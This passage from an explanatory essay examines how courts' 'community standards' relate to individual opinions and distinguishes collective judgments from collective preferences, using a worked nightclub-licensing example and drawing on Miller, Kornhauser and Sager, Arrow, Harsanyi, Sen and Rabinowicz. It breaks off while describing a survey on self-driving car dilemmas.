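# Community standards and majority preferences: how collective judgments differ from collective preferences

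## Community standards, votes and the problem of combining opinions

A community standard is a line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct that a court attributes to a community as a whole. In American obscenity cases, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, jurors ask what the average person, "applying contemporary community standards," would find in a work. Negligence law measures a defendant's care against that of a reasonable person. Contract law treats some conduct as bad faith because it violates "community standards of decency, fairness or reasonableness," a phrase the law professor Jay Feinman quotes from a leading restatement of American contract law. In defamation law, as the legal philosopher John Gardner observes, the moral views of the reasonable person determine which statements count as defamatory.

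To find a community's standard, a court has to ask the community's members or imagine their answers, and the members disagree. The law-and-economics scholar Alan D. Miller, in *The Problem of Obscenity*, points out that in nearly seventy years of using the community standards test, the US Supreme Court has never explained how the community's standard relates to the standards of its individual members. (The leading case, *Miller v. California* of 1973, is not named after him.) *Collective Standards* (Miller 2019) describes a problem common to obscenity, negligence, contract, defamation and international law, which is how to combine many opinions into one. Anyone doing this must first decide whether to ask people what they think is allowed or what they would like, since these are different questions.

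### Preferences, judgments and standards

A preference is a person's ranking of options by what they want, and that person has the final say on it. A judgment is a claim that something is true, and it can be right or wrong by a standard other than the speaker's wishes. *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986), an article on how panels of judges decide cases, illustrates the contrast with two examples. In one, a parent has promised three children a treat and lets them vote between the movies and miniature golf. In the other, three stewards at a horse race rule on a jockey's complaint that another jockey improperly cut her off.

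The parent asks the children what they want because their wants are supposed to settle the matter. The stewards report what they think happened and whether it broke the rules, and the race organizers use these opinions only as evidence about the race. So an outvoted child has not made a mistake, but when the stewards split two to one, at least one of them has.

A permissibility judgment is a judgment that an act or work may, or may not, be done or shown. It resembles the stewards' judgments less closely than the definition suggests. Stewards compare a race with a set of rules, but a resident who calls a nightclub unacceptable may have nothing so definite to point to. *Community Standards* (Miller 2013), which set out Miller's mathematical model of obscenity, describes standards as "subjective judgments", and philosophers disagree about what makes a moral claim a judgment at all.

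An individual standard is one person's sorting of all possible acts or works into acceptable and unacceptable. In Miller's model, it is the set of works that the person considers obscene, out of all the works that anyone has created, will create or could create. The standard doesn't include the person's reasons, so two people who consider exactly the same works obscene have the same standard, even if one objects out of piety and the other out of concern for the actors. A community standard is the same kind of sorting, but for a community instead of one person.

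These definitions do not require the community's sorting to depend on its members' sortings. Miller assumes that it does, and calls this the aggregation hypothesis, which says that anyone who knew every individual standard would know enough to work out the community standard. He says he cannot prove it, but gives two reasons for it. The first is that "community standards" would be an odd name for a standard taken from moral philosophy without regard to the residents, though a court could in principle adopt one. He also suggests that courts may want the tie to individuals because it limits judges and jurors, who could otherwise announce whatever standard they liked. This second reason is weaker in practice because, as he notes, American courts generally do not require evidence of the local standard, so jurors do any combining of opinions mentally.

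The same issue arises with the reasonable person standard. In *The "Reasonable Man" and other legal standards*, Miller credits the economist Ariel Rubinstein with first asking whether one can derive the reasonable person from the views of actual people.

Even under the aggregation hypothesis, someone must decide who belongs to the community. In *A Group's a Group, No Matter How Small*, Miller and Perry discuss a Florida case in which a Jews for Jesus bulletin falsely implied that a Jewish woman had come to share the group's beliefs. Whether the report was defamatory may depend on which community the court consults, the general population or the Jewish minority. Formal models start from a fixed list of people, so the law has to make that choice.

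### Social choice theory

An aggregation rule is a fixed method that turns any list of individual opinions into one collective opinion. The most familiar is majority rule, which adopts any opinion that more than half of people hold. Social choice theory studies such methods in general. In *Social Choice Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List describes the field as a cluster of models and results about turning individual inputs, such as votes, preferences, judgments or levels of welfare, into collective outputs of the same sorts.

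The subject began in eighteenth-century France with Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda. Condorcet studied both judgments and preferences. He showed that majority voting can be a good way for jurors to reach a correct verdict, given certain assumptions about the jurors. He also showed that with three or more options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the twentieth century the American economist Kenneth Arrow changed how people worked on these problems by considering a whole class of voting methods at once, rather than a single method as Condorcet had. He wrote down five axioms, which are properties that an aggregation rule is required to have, and asked which methods satisfied them. He found that no method satisfies all five for preferences over three or more options.

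Theorists state axioms, the conditions a decent voting rule must meet, and work out which rules meet them, because there are too many possible rules to inspect one by one. Suppose that three people each vote +1 or −1 on a question and that the group's answer can be +1, −1 or 0 for a tie. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible lists of votes. A rule assigns one of three answers to each list, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 different rules, including one that makes the less popular side win every time. A town has more voters, so the number of possible rules is far larger.

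Under majority rule, the collective answer depends on the sum of the votes, v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ, where n is the number of people. The answer is +1 if the sum is above zero and −1 if it is below zero, and a sum of exactly zero is a tie. The formula is the same whether +1 means "I want this" or "this is so", so it is easy to apply a result about one kind of vote to the other without noticing. This causes a good part of the trouble with community standards.

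### A hundred adults and a nightclub

A town of 100 adults considers a proposal for a late-night club. Each adult has an opinion on whether the club would be permissible there, and each either wants it open or wants it closed. The opinions fall out like this:

| Number of adults | Judge the club permissible? | Want it open? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Yes | Yes |
| 35 | Yes | No |
| 35 | No | No |
| 5 | No | Yes |
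| **Total: 100** | **60 yes, 40 no** | **30 yes, 70 no** |

The views of the 25 and of the 35 in the third row need little explanation. A typical member of the second row might live near the site, think the owner is entitled to open a club, and strongly hope the plan fails. The last five think a club would wrong the people who sleep nearby, but they want it anyway because they are young and have nowhere else to dance.

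The town votes yes by 60 to 40 on whether the club is acceptable there, and no by 70 to 30 on whether residents want it. In the notation above, the votes sum to +20 on the first question and −40 on the second. No one changed their mind between the two counts or miscounted. One local newspaper could accurately report that the town finds the club acceptable, and another that the town rejects it.

The split depends on the second row. Of the 100 people, 60 judge the club permissible and 70 want it closed, so at least 30 (60 + 70 − 100) must do both, and in the table 35 do. Any two majorities of the same population share at least one member, so whenever a majority finds something permissible and a majority wants it stopped, at least one person holds both views.

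Changing the views of those 35 people also shows this. If they decided on reflection that the club is not permissible, only 25 adults would judge it permissible, and both counts would go against it. If they instead came to want the club, 65 would want it open, and both counts would go in its favor. The five in the last row matter much less. If they wanted the club closed, like everyone else who disapproves of it, the vote on preferences would be 75 to 25 for closing it, and the conflict would remain.

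The outcome also depends on the rule for combining opinions. If the town let a club open unless three-quarters of the adults wanted it closed, 70 would be too few and the club would open, even though no one had changed their mind.

Some licensing laws explicitly make residents' wants a factor in the decision. Colorado's statute on alcohol licenses (Public.Law, *C.R.S. Section 44-3-312*) requires the local authority to consider "the desires of the adult inhabitants" along with the reasonable requirements of the neighborhood, the number of outlets already there and other matters. According to the City of Boulder's *Neighborhood Input for License Approval*, applicants usually supply the evidence by taking a petition door to door in an area that typically reaches at least half a mile from the site. They may collect signatures from residents aged 21 or over and from people who own or manage a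 business there. The petition is meant to show what people want, but the authority weighs it with the other factors rather than treating it as a referendum.

Denver goes further and excludes one kind of moral opinion. According to Congress Park Neighbors' *Community Guide to Liquor Licensing*, which relies on city rules from 2013, residents can base a lack of desire for a new outlet on anything except the belief that alcohol is evil and should be banned. In the invented town, this rule would admit the objections of all 35 people in the second row, who do not want the club near them. Of the 35 in the third row, those who object to noise at three in the morning could say so, but those who object to drinking itself could not. The exclusion is narrow, and a neighbor who thinks late opening is unfair to families could presumably still be heard, but it shows officials trying to separate wants from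 moral judgments in an ordinary hearing.

An obscenity jury has to say what the community's standards condemn. A juror who reports only that most of the neighbors would be happier without a certain bookshop has arguably answered a different question.

### What the example leaves open

The example and its two-column table give each resident two opinions, but someone could object that real people do not have two. Perhaps "it's permissible, but I don't want it" expresses a single mixed wish, and "it's impermissible" is a forceful way of saying that one doesn't want something. The person around the corner from the club would deny this, but people are not always the best judges of what their own words mean. If the objection is right, the second row rests on a confusion and, by the arithmetic above, the conflict between the majorities disappears.

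If there are two attitudes, it is unclear which one a community standard consists of. The club's lawyer would cite the 60 and the neighbors' lawyer the 70, and each could claim to speak for the community. Much depends on how people are asked. A juror, a petitioner on a doorstep and a pollster may all believe they are asking about community standards while collecting answers from different columns.

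Majority rule raises different problems for preferences and judgments. It gives each resident's wish the same weight, which seems fair when the town is choosing something for itself, but it lets 70 people with a mild wish for quiet defeat 30 who may care much more. With judgments, the problem is that 60 people can all be wrong. A community standard also has to sort every possible act or work, not just one item like the club, and Miller argues that majority rule can break down altogether at that task.

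## What distinguishes a judgment from a preference

Whether each resident in the nightclub example really has two opinions depends on how a judgment differs from a preference. For Kornhauser and Sager, a preference is limited, meaning that it concerns only the person's own values and advantage, and sovereign, meaning that the person is the final authority on it. A judgment is neither, because the person making it claims that everyone who thinks clearly about the question should agree, and has no special authority over the answer.

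"X prefers meat" and "Y prefers fish" can both be true, so these preferences don't put X and Y in disagreement about any fact. But if X judges that meat is the healthier food and Y judges that fish is, at least one of them is wrong, because the two judgments cannot both be true.

### Disagreement as a reason to think again

Disagreement over a judgment gives each side a reason to reconsider. Suppose that X calculates 121 × 11 as 1,321 and Y correctly gets 1,331. When they compare answers, both learn that someone has made a mistake, and both have a reason to check their work before either knows who made it. That reason may be weak. Y might skip the check because X is bad at arithmetic, there is no time, or an answer within ten percent is good enough.

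When X learns that Y prefers fish, she learns nothing of this kind about her own preference for meat, though she may still change her order. In one case that Kornhauser and Sager consider, she had chosen meat partly for her health and discovers, through the disagreement, that she had the nutritional facts wrong. She corrects her belief about nutrition, but she still wants to eat healthily. In another case, X simply likes to agree with Y. Kornhauser and Sager say that this disagreement causes the change but is not a reason for it. That description is slightly odd, since someone who likes agreeing with Y does have a reason to order the fish. But she has no reason to think that her earlier preference was a mistake.

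Likewise, a resident in the town who judges the club impermissible has some reason to recheck her grounds when she hears that 60 neighbors disagree, even if she reaches the same conclusion. A resident who wants the club closed has nothing to recheck when she hears that 30 neighbors want it open.

People also do not have to defend their preferences to have them counted. Kornhauser and Sager, in *The Many as One* (2004), describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Jane votes for the bistro because it is around the corner, although she thinks the rib restaurant serves better food. Her friends care about the food and not the walk, but they have no grounds for discounting her vote. If the three were judging a cooking contest, her friends would have grounds to discount a vote cast for that reason.

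The word "limited" can mislead, because people's preferences can concern other people. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, imagine a Mr A who does not wish to read a certain book but wishes even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. His stronger wish is still a preference, even though it is about someone else's reading, since it reflects his own values and he has the final say on whether he holds it. He makes a judgment only if he claims that Ms B ought not to read the book, or that no shop may sell it to her, and she can then tell him that he is wrong. The later article by Kornhauser and Sager handles this better than the original one, because it describes judgments as general, rather than personal, in their scope of authority. On that wording, a preference can be about anything, but it has only a limited claim on other people's agreement.

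The distinction between judgments and preferences matters a good deal for obscenity, because people's wishes are often about what other people read and watch. Mr A's strong feelings about Ms B's book are not in themselves an opinion about what is permissible.

### Why a group asks for one or the other

In Kornhauser and Sager's terms, the parent in one example values the children's preferences intrinsically, while the race organizers in the other value the stewards' judgments only as a means to the truth about the race. The difference matters when better information turns up after the vote. If a clear film of the race showed that the accused jockey was innocent, the organizers would have good reason to set aside a vote against her. If the children chose miniature golf and the parent then read that the movie was a masterpiece, the parent might tell them and let them vote again, but could not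 say that they had been wrong about what they wanted.

The parent has an obvious reason to ask all three children, since all three are going. The organizers' reason for using three stewards is less obvious, because one competent steward could watch the race. Anyone who defends the larger panel has to show that it is more likely to be accurate than a single steward.

A claim about someone's preferences is itself a judgment. The question "Do the children prefer the movies?" has a correct answer, and a parent who guesses can get it wrong. When a Colorado licensing authority considers the desires of the adult inhabitants, it is judging what the residents prefer. Although the residents decide what they want, the officials could be wrong about it if they relied on a petition that missed half the street.

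Utilitarianism is one possible reason for collecting preferences, but it does not turn them into judgments. Someone might object that a utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that best satisfies people's preferences, uses the children's votes as a means to a moral truth. Kornhauser and Sager reply that the utilitarian still values the preferences because people hold them. The moral truth comes in later and depends on those preferences.

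### Right answers that people have made

A judgment needs a right answer, but that answer need not be an objective truth about the universe. For Kornhauser and Sager, it is enough that people agree on the criteria for settling disputes. This matters for questions of decency, which may seem to have no right answer. Their example is the pick-up basketball games on Sixth Avenue in Manhattan. People invented basketball, and a game has a score only because the players follow certain rules, but each game still has a true score at every moment. A spectator who states the score is making a judgment, and she is wrong if she says her favorites are ahead when they are two points behind.

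They contrast this with a game that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called scorer's discretion. In that game, no fixed rule binds the scorer. She cannot get the score wrong, because the score is whatever she says it is. Hart argued that judges are not playing this game when they decide cases.

People make community standards, but that does not mean opinions about them are only preferences. A juror who says that the town's standards allow nudity in a film is making a claim about the town, and the claim can be false. A jury that condemns a film because the jurors dislike it is acting like a scorer who awards points at will instead of following the rules of the game.

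The comparison with basketball fits jurors better than residents. The score of a game does not depend on the spectators' opinions, but on Miller's aggregation hypothesis, the community standard does depend on the residents' opinions. If each resident were asked only what the community's standard is, each would have to consult the opinions of the others, who would in turn be consulting hers.

The residents therefore need a question of their own, such as whether a club may open on this street. To answer it, they can consider how late other bars stay open, what the town has put up with before, and what people owe to neighbors who are trying to sleep. They can make this judgment without a rulebook. Kornhauser and Sager imagine a tribunal of three Wise Persons who settle a small society's disputes without being bound by its earlier decisions. Each votes for the result she thinks best for the society.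 Her vote is still a judgment, because she is trying to work out what is best for everyone rather than saying what would suit her, and she could be wrong.

How well shared criteria can explain what makes a judgment right depends on how much the residents agree about what counts. Basketball players agree almost completely about what a basket is. In a town where half the people think the main question about a film is whether it offends God, and the other half think that is irrelevant, there may be no shared criteria. The residents might still be making judgments, but they would need some other account of what makes those judgments right.

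Two people can also give different answers without either being wrong if they observe from different positions. Gilardone and Baujard (2013), in *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy*, discuss the economist Amartya Sen's example of how large the moon looks compared with the sun. The answer depends on whether the observer is on Earth or in space, not on her taste. In the same way, a resident next to the club's back door and one two miles away may disagree about whether the music is loud, and both may be accurately describing what they hear. They contradict each other only if they are answering the same question, such as whether the music is too loud for the people next door.

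### Can people be wrong about what they want?

One objection to the distinction is that preferences are just judgments about a personal subject. People sometimes seem to be wrong about what they want. Neurosis, ideology, brainwashing or carelessness can lead someone to pursue things she would not want if she thought clearly. If so, it is hard to see how she can be the final authority on what she wants.

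Kornhauser and Sager answer that a person can make an error of this kind only if something is distorting her view of her own desires. Once the distortion is gone, she will recognize what she really wants, so her undistorted self remains the authority. They contrast this with whether her ankle is broken, which she can be wrong about in a much more ordinary way.

John Harsanyi, an economist and defender of utilitarianism, takes a similar view in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection. He separates manifest preferences, which show in what people actually do, from true preferences. A person's true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He still insists that the final test of what is good for a person is her own true preferences.

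These answers mostly succeed, but they weaken what "final authority" means. A woman's sister may predict better than the woman herself what she would want after sleeping on it and learning the facts, so the woman is not always the best source of information about her own preferences. But the sister is still predicting the woman's own attitude. If the woman sleeps on it, learns the facts and still wants the fish, the sister cannot appeal to anything else to show that the woman really wants the meat. Someone who disputes a patient's view of an ankle can always appeal to the bone, which is broken or whole regardless of how the patient feels about it on reflection.

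On this reading, residents may be wrong about what they want if they sign a petition against the club because they think it will close at four in the morning, when the license would require it to close at eleven. They could correct themselves if they were told the real closing time. An official who believes that they would come to love the club is only making a prediction about them.

The answers are weaker when the distortion is deep. Sen and Williams point out that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or social conditioning may keep her from thinking of it. If the conditioning began in early childhood and shaped everything she values, it may be unclear what her true preference is, or whether she has one. This suggests that what people want can be a poor guide to what is good for them. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base policy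 on preferences, but it does not show that preferences are judgments.

### Are value judgments preferences underneath?

The opposite objection is that judgments about values are really preferences. People arguing about what is right eventually reach a value they cannot justify further, and on this view they have simply chosen it. Someone who thinks the club is impermissible because sleep matters more than dancing would then be expressing a preference for a town where sleep comes first.

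Kornhauser and Sager find this a strange picture of moral argument. They imagine that X thinks every human life is deeply and equally valuable, while Y thinks nobody needs to value any life except their own. Even if neither can persuade the other, each thinks the other is badly wrong, and neither regards the dispute as a difference in taste, like preferring meat or fish.

The example shows how people understand their own moral claims, which is some evidence about what those claims are, but it does not show that any of them are true. They cite the philosopher J. L. Mackie's *Ethics* (1977) as a careful argument for the view they reject, but Mackie could accept everything in the example. He agreed that people claim objectivity when they make ordinary moral judgments, and argued that this claim is mistaken.

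Their second answer holds even if ultimate values really are preferences. People can still make claims of the form "Given that I hold value A, B follows," and those claims can be right or wrong. A person who starts from the importance of sleep and concludes that the club may play loud music until dawn has probably made a mistake. So even a thorough skeptic about values needs the distinction between preferences and judgments to describe how people reason from their values.

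This second answer is enough for their purposes because they were writing about courts, where legal doctrine provides many shared premises. They say they do not need to defeat the skeptic to study panels of judges. The answer is less useful for a town. Suppose one resident begins from religious duty and concludes that a film is unacceptable, while another begins from individual liberty and concludes that it is acceptable. If only the steps from value to verdict can be right or wrong, the two may disagree without either having made an error, and a vote between them would combine conclusions drawn from different premises.

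Expressivists about ethics hold that a moral statement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, instead of describing a moral fact. They can explain why X tells Y that Y is wrong, since X disapproves of Y's attitude and wants everyone else to disapprove of it too. They can also keep both columns of the nightclub table. A resident who disapproves of anyone opening a club there has a different attitude from one who merely wants the club closed, because the first resident's disapproval comes with a demand on other people.

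An expressivist would doubt the comparison with the stewards. There is a fact about whether the jockey cut off her rival, and the stewards' votes are evidence about it. If 60 residents approve of the club and there is no moral fact behind their approval, it is hard to say what their votes are evidence of, beyond their own attitudes. Some expressivists reply that they can make sense of moral truth in their own terms, and if they are right, the comparison may still hold. So expressivism need not reduce judgments to preferences, but it does challenge the idea that a group's moral judgments can be accurate.

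### Tastes, interests and ethical preferences

Economists had drawn several similar distinctions before 1986 that are easy to mistake for this one, but an example helps to separate them. A man who lives across town from the proposed club, and would never hear it, wants it blocked because his sister lives next door to the site. For Kornhauser and Sager, this is a preference because it is about what he wants, even though he wants it for someone else's sake.

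In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Kenneth Arrow separates tastes from values. He assumes that each individual can rank all possible "social states," which are full descriptions of who has which goods, who does what work, and what the society does collectively, including the statues it puts up. A person's tastes are the ranking based on their own direct consumption. Their values are the ranking they reach after adding their general standards of equity. The brother's own consumption is the same with or without the club, so his wish does not belong with his tastes. It fits better with values, which for Arrow include all of a person's desires, including the "socializing" ones.

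Arrow admits that the line is not clear cut, since a person may enjoy a neighbor's well-kept lawn in almost the same way as their own. He also says there is no formal difference between a man's dislike of factory smoke on his land and his extreme distaste for "heathenism in Central Africa." Most people would say that only the dislike of smoke should count in social policy, but Arrow thinks deciding which preferences to count is itself a value judgment.

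Both of Arrow's rankings reflect what the individual finds desirable. He calls the idea of a social good independent of people's desires Platonic, and says that the modern temperament finds it meaningless. So a person's values, in his sense, are preferences about a wider range of things, not attempts to find an answer that exists apart from what people want. Mr A's wish that Ms B should not read the book would be part of his values, even if he has no view about whether she is entitled to read it. Treating Arrow's values as permissibility judgments would therefore count many wishes about other people's conduct as judgments about what is allowed.

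Sen came closer in 1977, when he distinguished combining people's interests from combining their judgments. Kornhauser and Sager cite his distinction as a forerunner of their own but read him as placing the difference in the kind of information that goes into a decision. Gilardone and Baujard stress that Sen used the distinction to object to a single framework for every problem of social choice and to argue that Arrow's framework was inadequate for combining interests.

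An interest, in the ordinary sense, also differs somewhat from a preference. A smoker may want a cigarette that is against her interests, and her doctor may know this better than she does. A person's interests are therefore limited to her own good, but she does not have the final say on what they are. The brother's wish is still a preference even though it falls outside his own interests, at least on a narrow view of them.

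The word "preference" causes part of the confusion. Gilardone and Baujard explain that social choice theorists use it for any consistent ranking, whether it represents choices, satisfied desires or something else. They argue that Sen's later philosophy needs a richer idea of judgment, in which people's views depend on their positions and can change as they learn more and talk to each other. A ranking supplied at the start of a calculation doesn't show how people's positions shaped it or how it might change.

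Harsanyi's distinction is about impartiality. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, distinguished subjective preferences from ethical ones, and in the essay collected by Sen and Williams he calls them personal and moral. Personal preferences guide everyday behavior. They need not be selfish, but they usually give extra weight to oneself, one's family and one's friends. Ethical preferences give everyone's interests the same weight. To find one's ethical preference between two societies, one imagines having an equal chance of occupying every position in them. A rational person would then choose the society with the highest average utility:

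W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

Here U₁ is the utility, or level of preference satisfaction, of the first person, and n is the number of people. Suppose opening the club would raise the utility of 30 residents by 5 units each and lower that of the other 70 by 1 unit each. The total change is 150 − 70 = 80, so the average rises by 0.8. All 100 residents, including the 70 who would be worse off, should then have an ethical preference for opening the club.

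The calculation requires comparing utility between people, which Harsanyi thought possible by imagining oneself in another person's position with that person's tastes. In his article, Arrow assumes that utility cannot be measured in any way relevant to welfare. Harsanyi also leaves out wishes that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, so he would not count the loss to a resident who wanted the club closed purely out of spite toward its owner.

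Harsanyi and Arrow would both call the brother's wish unselfish, but they classify it differently. Harsanyi distinguishes personal preferences from impartial ones, and he counts the wish as personal because it gives the sister extra weight. Arrow counts it as a value because it goes beyond the brother's own consumption.

Despite their name, Harsanyi's "ethical preferences" are much like judgments in Kornhauser and Sager's sense. Two people who agree on the facts and on how to compare utilities should have the same ethical preferences. When two people's ethical preferences differ, at least one of them has presumably got a fact or a comparison wrong, or has let self-interest interfere, so neither can settle the disagreement just by stating a preference.

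Even so, an ethical preference differs from a permissibility judgment because it ranks outcomes from better to worse without setting a limit on which are acceptable. A resident might think, considering everyone impartially, that the town would be better on average without the club, but still think the owner is entitled to open it, just as people are entitled to do many things that are not for the best.

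## Whether one person's judgment and preference can disagree

A resident who thinks the town would be better off without the nightclub, but also thinks it is acceptable for the owner to open it, seems to hold two conflicting opinions. The nightclub example depends on such people existing. Anyone who doubts that they do has to find another explanation for some very ordinary behavior.

### Four ordinary cases

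People tolerate things they dislike. In his 1959 lecture *The Enforcement of Morals*, the English judge Patrick Devlin observed that nine men out of ten may disapprove of what the tenth is doing and still say that it is not their business. He gave the example of an Englishman of his time, who might think another man's religion false but would treat it as that man's private affair. The Englishman's ancestors would have forbidden it because they thought heresy destroyed society.

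Devlin's nine men differ a little from the club's neighbors. A neighbor who hates loud music need not think that the people playing it are doing anything wrong. The nine men may well think that the tenth is doing wrong, and they leave him alone because they also think that nobody should interfere. They have made two judgments, one about the act and one about stopping it, and a pollster who asks them whether the act is "acceptable" could get either answer. (Canadian courts have tried to avoid this ambiguity in obscenity cases by asking what people would tolerate others seeing.)

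People also want things that they judge to be wrong, like the five young residents who think the club would wrong its neighbors but long to dance there. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz (2011) writes in *Democracy* that someone can consider b better than a and still prefer a. She may think that a is better for herself, although b is better overall, or she may be irrational. The young residents fit the first explanation. A man would fit the second if he expected to spend his rent money at the club, thought its opening would be bad for him and for everyone else, and still wanted it to open.

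A skeptic could explain away the conflict in the case of self-interest, but not in the case of the man with the rent money, who thinks the club is worse on every score. In the case of self-interest, the skeptic could say that the person makes two judgments, "the club is good for me" and "the club is bad overall," which answer different questions and so do not conflict. Rabinowicz mentions a similar reading of elections, in which each voter reports whether a proposal is good for that voter. Even on this reading, the town would still have two different judgments to count, because "good for me" does not mean "permissible."

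People can also judge without having a preference. A woman who is about to move to another city might consider the noise and the zoning when a neighbor asks her about the club, and decide that the owner may open it, without caring whether it opens. Race organizers want their stewards to be roughly this indifferent, since a steward who has bet on a horse is a worse judge of the race. The nightclub table leaves out people with no preference because it has only two options, wanting the club open or wanting it closed.

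People also have preferences about things they have never judged. Rabinowicz notes that someone can prefer a to b without a clear view of which is better. A man who likes quiet evenings may sign a petition against a club without ever considering what its owner is entitled to do. If a pollster then asks him whether the club is permissible, he will probably come up with an answer on the spot, and the easiest answer is the one that fits his preference. Surveys may therefore make people's judgments and preferences look more alike than they would be if people had thought about the question first.

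None of this proves that one person's judgment and preference can disagree. Rabinowicz says he assumes the difference between preferring and judging better, and the four cases only describe people in terms that a skeptic might reject. Two theories, one from economics and one from moral philosophy, give the skeptic a reason to reject those terms.

### Reading a person's attitudes off her choices

Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference that goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. If a shopper buys apples when she could have had pears for the same price, she prefers apples, whatever she may say. Someone who takes this approach strictly can argue as follows:

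1. The only good evidence of what a person thinks about her options is what she chooses.
2. If her choices are consistent, a single ranking of the options accounts for all of them.
3. A sincere judgment would make some difference to what she chooses, so that ranking already reflects it.
4. Therefore she has no separate judgment that could disagree with the ranking.

This argument has some force. If a man says that the owner has every right to open the club, then lies to the licensing board to stop him, his neighbors will reasonably doubt that he believes what he says. But in *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) gave reasons to reject the argument, starting with a distinction between sympathy and commitment. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and helping the victim makes you feel better. If it does not make you feel worse off,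 but you think it is wrong and are ready to help stop it, your concern is commitment. Someone who acts from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for her, so Sen concludes that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare."

He illustrates the point with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B takes the large one. When A complains that this is unfair, B asks which apple he would have taken. A says the smaller one, and B replies that A has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. B would be right if A's choices were all there was to know about him. But A is angry, so he probably wanted the large apple and would have taken the small one because he thought he should.

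Sen points out that one can define a person's interests so that she furthers them whatever she does. An economist could use such a definition to insist that A preferred the small apple, since he would have taken it if he had been the one choosing. The claim that people always do what they most prefer is then true by definition, so it can't be used to determine whether A wanted the small apple or thought he ought to take it.

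Manners also pose a problem for the second premise. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses another of Sen's examples, about a guest and a basket of fruit. The guest takes an apple if the basket holds two, but leaves it if there is only one, because taking the last apple would be rude. No single ranking of "apple" and "nothing" produces both choices, yet he is not being irrational. An economist can repair the ranking by treating "taking the last apple" as a different option from "taking an apple," but she can only tell that this repair is right if she knows what the guest considers rude. She is then using his judgment to explain his choices, when the argument was supposed to infer the judgment from them.

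As for the first premise, Sen argues that economists cannot tell from observed choices alone how far people act from commitment, and that they also need introspection and discussion. Suppose a town council member votes to license the club. She may love nightclubs, or she may hate them but think the owner has met every legal requirement. Her vote is the same in both cases, and the simplest way to learn her reason would be to ask her. She could lie, but people can also disguise their motives by how they act.

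Sen proposes replacing a person's single ranking with several rankings and a ranking of those rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) gives the example of someone who says, "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more." She prefers the taste of lamb to that of lentils, but thinks it would be better to be a person who preferred lentils. She may order lentils because of this second opinion, while another diner may order them because he loves them. A waiter who only writes down orders cannot tell the two apart. Sen says that a person with a single all-purpose ranking, who has no use for such distinctions, "must be a bit of a fool."

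A ranking of rankings need not be a moral judgment, since the woman may wish she liked lentils because they are cheap. It also doesn't determine what she will order. *Amartya Sen's commitments* reports Sen's complaint that Harsanyi's pair of rankings, one personal and one ethical, gives a person no way to choose when the two conflict, and adds that there is still no good theory of how people combine principles, loyalties and self-interest when they decide. But the argument from revealed preference assumes that a person has only one ranking, so it fails if a person has two, even if nobody knows how people choose between them.

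Some theorists instead remove the gap by translating preferences into judgments. Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit do so for mathematical purposes. In their translation, if X likes a at least as much as b, then "from X's perspective" a is at least as good as b. Rabinowicz objects that if this phrase just means "according to X," the translation ignores the difference between liking something and thinking it good. The translation may still be useful in a proof about the logical structure of rankings, where that difference has no effect, but it is not evidence that people's preferences and judgments always match.

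### Whether a moral judgment must move the person who makes it

The theory from moral philosophy is motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must be moved, at least a little, not to do it. It has a good deal of intuitive appeal. If a man announces that eating meat is wrong and orders a steak every night without the slightest reluctance, his friends will conclude that he doesn't mean it. A skeptic about the five young residents could build on this:

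1. If they sincerely judge that opening the club would be wrong, the judgment gives them some motivation against it.
2. Motivation against the club is a desire that it not open.
3. Nobody who desires that the club not open can also want it to open.
4. So either they do not want the club or they do not really think it wrong.

The third premise is false because people often want incompatible things. Someone trying to give up smoking, for example, may still want a cigarette. Similarly, a dancer might feel some reluctance about the club because of the neighbors but a much stronger desire to go there. She would want the club on balance, even though her judgment still gave her some motivation against it. Internalists need only claim that she feels this reluctance.

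To rule her out, an internalist would have to claim that a sincere moral judgment always produces the strongest motive. Socrates defends something like this in Plato's *Protagoras*, where he argues that nobody knowingly does the worse thing. The usual objection is weakness of will, or acting against one's own better judgment. Someone who agrees with Socrates has to say that a smoker who says he should quit but lights up anyway has briefly changed his mind, or never quite believed it. That is probably true of some smokers, but it is harder to believe of one who hides the cigarettes from his children, tells them never to start, and feels ashamed while he is smoking. And if a person's ideals were just some of her preferences, it would be hard to explain what happens when she gives in to a preference and falls short of an ideal.

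Many internalists accept weakness of will and adjust their theory to allow for it. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith holds that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. His view therefore allows for irrational people who lack this motivation, and irrational people were half of Rabinowicz's explanation. Externalists deny that moral judgments must motivate at all. They cite people such as the severely depressed, who may see clearly what they ought to do but feel no motivation to do it.

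Internalism also applies much less to judgments of permission than to judgments of wrongdoing. An internalist will expect me to feel some pull toward visiting my grandmother if I judge that I ought to, but nobody should expect me to feel drawn to orange paint because I judge that people may paint their houses orange. So internalists can accept that 35 residents think the club permissible and want it closed. The conflict between the two majorities depends on those 35, so it would remain even if internalists could show that the five young residents were confused.

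### Experiments on what people approve and what they choose

Several psychologists have asked the same people for both a moral opinion and a personal choice. For *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed Americans online about self-driving cars that might have to kill either their passenger or pedestrians. In the first survey, 76 percent of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

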